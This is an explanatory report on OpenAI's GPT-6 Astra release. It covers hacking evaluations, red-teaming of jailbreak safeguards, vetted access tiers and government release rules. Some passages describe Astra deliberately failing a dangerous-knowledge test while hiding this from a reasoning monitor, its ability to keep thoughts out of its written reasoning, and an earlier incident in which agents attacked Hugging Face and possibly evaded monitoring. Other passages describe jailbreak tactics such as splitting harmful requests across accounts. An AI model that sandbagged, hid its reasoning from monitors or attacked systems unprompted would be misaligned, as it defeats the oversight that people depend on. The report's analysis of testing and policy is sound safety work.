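The evidence for the final rating came mostly from two long tests on real software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave the model a goal, the source code and some common research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working exploit for a widely used browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In the other test,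 Astra took 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from its training data, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra achieved full control in 31.5% of attempts on this test, compared with 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

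An outside assessment by the security company Irregular was less clear. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one success in which the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which would ordinarily contain the attack.

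The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's own experts had demonstrated two. The company could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating and looser rules, so its choice of the higher one is some evidence that it took the tests seriously. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), gives a less flattering explanation, calling the rating "an admission and an advertisement at the same time". It also notes that Anthropic, using its own scale, put a comparably powerful Mythos model from the same week in a lower risk category. Ratings are therefore of little use for comparing models from different companies.

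OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September and said in the same post that it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release. A new round of internal attacks on those safeguards was still under way. It published the results when it released the model on 3 September.

### How OpenAI tested the safeguards

OpenAI tested refusal training separately from the other safeguards, using attacks written by other AI models. Half came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. On the most severe biological requests, the refusal rate rose from 10.3% to 98.2%. These comparisons favor Astra, because OpenAI had chosen attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the hacking attacks. If an attacker picked ten of the hacking attacks at random, each with an 8.5% chance of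 working, at least one would get past Astra's refusals about 59% of the time, and the other safeguards would have to stop it.

Those safeguards resemble Fable 5's two-stage system. The company also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, and can suspend or ban them.

OpenAI then attacked the complete system. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. Part of this automated search used about 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time just to run the model under attack. The internal attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and the confidential safeguard rules, which made flaws easier to find.

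Four private organisations also tested the safeguards and could see which layer had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock a wide enough range of forbidden behaviour and leave the model's abilities largely intact. The result therefore does not rule out narrower jailbreaks. OpenAI does not say how many hours or attempts the testing involved, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this evidence is.

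This part of the system card does not mention the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, so its failure to break Astra's would have been much stronger evidence than the same result from less successful testers. The card reports only the institute's separate work on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

In biology, OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical. The non-profit SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. As with Fable 5, part of the improvement came from a wider safety margin.

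### The risks OpenAI accepted

OpenAI does not dispute that safeguards can be circumvented. It considers it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find. The attacks it describes include splitting a harmful project into innocent steps across several accounts and taking over a trusted user's account. The worst outcomes it considered were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial institutions costing billions of dollars.

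Another risk is that Astra itself attacks something without being asked. It never tried to in the simulation OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added a monitor to the public version, which reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor cannot pause the model when requests come through some interfaces, and OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes.

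Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When the UK institute told models how to write out their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such deception reliably.

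In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that Astra hid anything without being told to. But the ability matters for the decision premise, because a model that can deliberately fail a test can get a lower danger rating. This is less of a concern for hacking, where Astra received the highest rating anyway, than for biology, where OpenAI decided against a Critical rating because Astra scored below the threshold on all four relevant tests.

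On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

The public version of Astra could review code for security flaws but was not supposed to create exploits (Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). People who need exploits for legitimate work have to apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's vetted-access programme. Companies apply for their teams, while individuals must verify their identity and turn on extra account security. Advanced use began with a small group of testers (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)), and OpenAI planned to widen access through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

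OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that this arrangement is meant to equip trusted defenders before attackers use offensive AI on a large scale. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. On simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission on their own systems, the ordinary version completed 7.4% and Daybreak Blue 76.9%. Some requests remained off limits even to Daybreak Blue, which completed only 3.5% of a separate set that included arbitrary hacking requests.

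Judging by these numbers, OpenAI seems to have withheld most of the exploit-writing ability from the public, as long as nobody gets past the safeguards. But this also makes a Daybreak account worth stealing, because a thief with one would not need a jailbreak. The activist who used stolen keys for Anthropic's models kept going for a month.

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra specialised for security work and trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns that malicious users could greatly strengthen cyberattacks with it. These customers belonged to a more restricted tier, Daybreak Red. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It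 Critical* (2026), a blog summary of the company's announcement, the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated highly severe, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes.

GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of the ExploitGym tasks, and Astra solved 42.4%. If the two tests were similar enough to compare, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for selected customers, is only moderately better at writing exploits than Astra, which OpenAI offers to everyone with safeguards. A failure of Astra's safeguards would therefore give users most of the exploit-writing ability that OpenAI means to restrict.

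### The unguarded model against a hardened network

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a clearer idea of what such a failure could mean. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has stronger security than the one Mythos Preview took over in April, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

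GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). This implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate above roughly 78% under these conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real attacker with an unguarded copy would need very little money or skill to run the attack. Nearly all the difficulty would lie in getting past the safeguards, so their strength matters more than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

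The test conditions favoured the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might well have noticed the intrusion, since in Irregular's separate tests Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection. The institute had also switched the safeguards off, so its result does not show how often people can get past them. In the expected-harm calculation, the test raises the estimate of H, the harm from a successful attack, but does not change the estimate of p, the probability of one.

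The institute believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. But GPT-6 Astra had already been public for almost three months, so the finding came too late to affect its release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences now.

### Should a Critical rating have stopped the release?

Critical is OpenAI's highest danger rating, so if a Critical model can go on sale two days after the company announces the rating, no capability test result can prevent a release. People who think the highest rating should rule out release can cite OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which would have required the company to show that its safeguards reduced the remaining danger to "medium". The current standard requires only that the risk be sufficiently small, and it is easier to meet because nobody has defined "sufficiently small".

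OpenAI answers that the rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, and that the safeguards prevent most users from using it that way. This distinction is fair, and the first framework also made it by taking safeguards into account. An automatic ban on Critical models would apply the strict version of the argument for withholding, and would have kept Astra's ordinary abilities from the public because of one ability that OpenAI could block separately.

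The expected-harm version gives a closer result. If the refusal rates are a fair guide to the whole system, attacks on the safeguards succeed about a fifth as often against Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol (8.5% instead of 41%). Astra is then riskier overall if each successful attack leads to more than about five times as much harm. That is quite possible for cyberattacks on well-defended targets, since Astra always beat a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never beat. It is less likely for ordinary crime, where older models already give plenty of help. The true threshold may be lower than five times, because OpenAI chose attacks known to work on its earlier models.

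Cappelen and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which better safeguards lead to the release of a more dangerous model. Withholding the exploit-writing ability would also prevent a good deal of harm, since open-weight models are still about half a year behind at hacking. The case for keeping that ability from the public, as OpenAI tried to do, is therefore strong, while the case for withholding the rest of the model is weaker. The main remaining question is whether OpenAI's block is reliable enough, and almost all the evidence on that comes from OpenAI and testers it selected.

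Under the precautionary version of the argument, the worst of OpenAI's scenarios would be enough to justify withholding, because an attack on a power grid or a self-spreading exploit could kill people before anyone repaired the flaw. But most damage to computer systems is easier to reverse than a pandemic, and delay is also dangerous if defenders need the model to find flaws that others will soon be able to exploit. OpenAI's phased access for defenders reduces the danger of delay without a public release. This weakens the company's claim that defenders' needs justify a public release, although vetted access reaches far fewer defenders.

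The weak claim of the argument for testing holds up well. Internal tests found jailbreaks that OpenAI could then mitigate, and the results changed both the timing of the work and what the public received. The ratings also evidently affect how OpenAI protects a model, which supports the claim. When OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, on 22 September, it rated both High and gave them the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6, without the additions it had made for Astra.

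The strong claim, that testing and repair made Astra safe enough to release, is harder to support. OpenAI never said beforehand what result would make it withhold the model, and it wrote the standard for a Critical model during the same weeks it was deciding whether Astra met it. Its leaders based their decision on a report that was kept confidential because the full details could help attackers. That secrecy is reasonable, but it means somebody independent has to read the report.

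In November, OpenAI took a step in this direction by announcing, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The plan includes rules for publishing findings, settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. For the next Critical model, OpenAI could go further by giving the UK institute several weeks to attack the version with safeguards and stating in advance what result would delay the launch. If the institute then found a universal jailbreak within hours, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the public would learn whether OpenAI would stop a release because of a test result.

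## What governments require before release

No law required OpenAI to get approval before it released Astra. But several governments have begun to make rules about how developers test and release such models, and these rules differ considerably in what developers must show.

### Four standards of proof

Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak in a new model after 40 hours. The developer fixes it, and the testers find nothing in another 1,000 hours.

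Under a rule that a model must have no known bypass, the developer may release it once the repair is done. This rule is easy to apply, but it leaves out what an attacker gains from the bypass, and it penalises thorough testing. A company that stopped testing after 30 hours would have found nothing and could have released the model sooner. The US government's demand in June that Anthropic repair Fable 5 or withdraw it came close to this standard.

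Under a rule against unreasonable risk, the likelihood and potential harm of an attack also matter, much as they do in the expected-harm version of the argument for withholding. A developer meets a duty of adequate testing if competent testers had enough time and access, and their findings may matter less than their methods. A disclosure rule is the most lenient, since the developer could release the model without fixing the jailbreak as long as it published an honest account of its tests.

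Who carries the burden of proof can matter as much as the standard. Suppose a law allows at most one successful jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attack. After 1,000 hours without a success, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three per 1,000 hours. That isn't enough to establish whether the model meets the limit, so the model stays off the market if the developer must prove that it does, and is released if the regulator must prove that it doesn't.

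### The order of 2 June

The main federal measure in the United States is an executive order that President Trump signed a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

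All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The review covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for it on that ground.

The order counts the 30 days from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. The government could therefore have the model for more than 30 days before the public gets it, but might have little time to object before the first outside companies get it. Press accounts tended to describe the 30 days as a review before public release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) does.

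Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. He cancelled the event, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him before he cancelled.

The government kept the resulting framework confidential. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear.

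### The request to OpenAI

The order's framework was not due until August, so in June the government used export controls, which are binding, to shut down Fable 5.

The government asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages. According to press reports quoted in the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, only a small group of business customers would have access during the preview, and the administration would approve them case by case.

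OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, as far as anyone has shown. But the government had just forced a competitor's best model offline, which must have made the request hard to refuse. Approving customers one at a time is also close to preclearance, which the June order expressly does not authorise. Nobody published what OpenAI would have to show to end the preview, so officials could decide for themselves what counted as enough proof.

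The request divided the president's allies in the technology industry. Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable 5 two weeks earlier, warned that restricting access to the best American models departed from Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The two positions are compatible, since Sacks had wanted the controls on Fable 5 lifted as soon as Anthropic fixed it. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky thought investors would value AI companies less if the government could delay their main products. Others welcomed some government involvement but wanted it predictable. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, complained of "a moving target" and supported clear regulation.

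### The September accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as the leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business, and OpenAI's president. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports.

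The accord had no dates until the companies met the president's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
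| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. None of the commitments makes a release depend on what the auditor finds. The companies also choose their auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to please them. An audit could still reveal a good deal. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". A competent auditor checking for such controls at OpenAI in June might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym tests.

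Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning it into regulation. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to study the risks.

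The task force also wants developers to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. Its leaders said they would not tolerate delays, but they discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

### New York and California

New York came close to forbidding unsafe releases. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation and sought fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

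The final text contains no such ban. The legislature repealed the earlier version, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, reviews its safeguards before a release and uses outside assessors. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer is exempt even if it does well on hacking tests. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above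 $500 million.

The final act is therefore mainly a disclosure law, but it also requires each company to follow its own framework. A company whose framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model violates the act if it releases one anyway. However, the state cannot require the framework to contain any particular limit, and vague commitments are hard to violate. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

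The fines are low, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered by most of the duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act forbids a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and need not include anything about the model's safety.

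The definitions cover biological weapons better than hacking. "Catastrophic risk" includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes an attack that a person directs from start to finish, even if the person used a jailbreak.

The law is better than Anthropic's severity scale in one respect. It excludes information that people can easily get from sources other than AI models, but it does not let a developer excuse a model because a rival's model gives the same help. The baseline therefore does not rise every time a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

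The replacement also narrowed the duty to report incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which generally means one that caused death, injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify, unless officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring and had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The repealed version covered critical failures of technical controls and models acting without a user's request, if either gave evidence of increased risk. A draft federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would cover any loss of control over a frontier model, even if no one was hurt.

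California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it defines catastrophic risk by similar numerical thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. Neither state requires an independent audit. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's bill originally required one, and California's expert working group had recommended one.

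Both laws cover internal use, which many other rules do not. New York requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. These summaries, which the public will not see, would cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2 if it was trained with enough computing power.

How long the state laws will last is uncertain. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some of those rules.

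### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the strongest testing duty. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. The act does not set a pass mark, such as a minimum number of testing hours without a jailbreak.

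A Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail to the act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and release a model only if its risk is within the limit. Their safeguards have to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and further training. They must also generally bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none.

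The code therefore combines adequate testing with a version of the unreasonable-risk standard. Its main weakness is that each company defines acceptable risk for itself. OpenAI's framework has the same weakness, but in Europe a regulator can at least ask the company to justify its definition.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but those rules are separate from the testing duties.

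The Commission can demand access to a model, require the developer to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need its approval to release a model, so a recall may come only after attackers have used the model.

The act also covers internal use only partly, because its duties for such models generally begin when a company places one on the European market. The case of Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, shows that oversight depends heavily on companies' cooperation. PPC Land reports that the Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic to get access to the model, confirmed on 1 June, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

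### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has the most experienced government testers, but no British law requires developers to let it test their models. The institute can publish its results but cannot delay a release.

In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, under which countries would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks. It is still only a proposal, and it will not give the institute or anyone else the power to stop a release unless countries write it into their own laws.

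### How the rules compare

| Rule | What the developer must show | Can it stop a release? | Who carries the burden of proof | Independent testers | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | No published standard; in practice, a repaired bypass | Yes | The developer, in practice | Government testers took part | Covered Anthropic's foreign staff |
| US order of 2 June | Nothing | No | Nobody | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | Models in development, if the developer agrees |
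| White House accord | Nothing before release | No | Nobody | Auditors the company hires | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, repealed text | No unreasonable risk | Yes, through a court | The state | Not required | Partly |
| RAISE Act, final text, and SB 53 | Disclosure and compliance with its own framework | No, if its papers are in order | The state | Not required | Yes |
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Adequate testing and risk the company has defined as acceptable | Yes, but without prior approval | Mostly the developer | Generally required by the code | Partly |
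| UK testing | Nothing | No | Nobody | A government institute, if the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |

The American government's strongest power has the least definite standard. Most rules with published standards cannot stop a release. The EU's rules can, but they let the company set the limit.

### Should a government be able to block a release?

The best reason for such a power is that a developer does not bear most of the harm its model may cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would cause 50 units of expected harm and bring the public 20 units of benefit. If the company would bear a tenth of the harm (5) and make a profit of 8, it would gain 3 by releasing the model, while everyone else would lose 25. A company that held back voluntarily would also lose customers to less careful rivals, which is why developers' own policies make allowances for competitors.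 A legal limit would apply to all developers.

The government also already has this power in a crude form. It stopped Fable 5 with a law written for other purposes, and even Anthropic accepted such a power in principle. A statute could therefore make the power narrower than it was in June.

One objection is that regulation favours incumbents. If the required tests cost $20 million, they take 4% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. Revenue thresholds like New York's protect small developers from most of this cost. They don't stop officials from choosing which customers get a model first, and those choices tend to favour large companies with good connections.

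Political misuse is a more serious danger. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that a government that can delay releases could pressure developers to make their models describe the world the way the government prefers. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6. But when Sacks denied that the order against Fable 5 had anything to do with Anthropic's lawsuit, outsiders had no published standard to check his denial against.

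A national power to delay or ban releases would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Axios notes that the government could slow American companies while Chinese ones face no such limit. A long ban would therefore prevent less harm, especially once comparable open weights are available. The argument is weaker against a delay of a few weeks, because open-weight models are still several months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

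The repealed New York text would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge, which would have made it harder to abuse the law to punish a company for its politics. But courts are slow, and a release can be impossible to reverse. A workable law could let an agency with specific evidence pause a release for a few weeks, and require it to go to court for anything longer. The law should limit the grounds for a pause to a published list of severe harms, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, so that officials could not block a model because of its opinions. Testers independent of both the company and the agency would examine the model during the pause, and the judge would see their full report even if the public could not.
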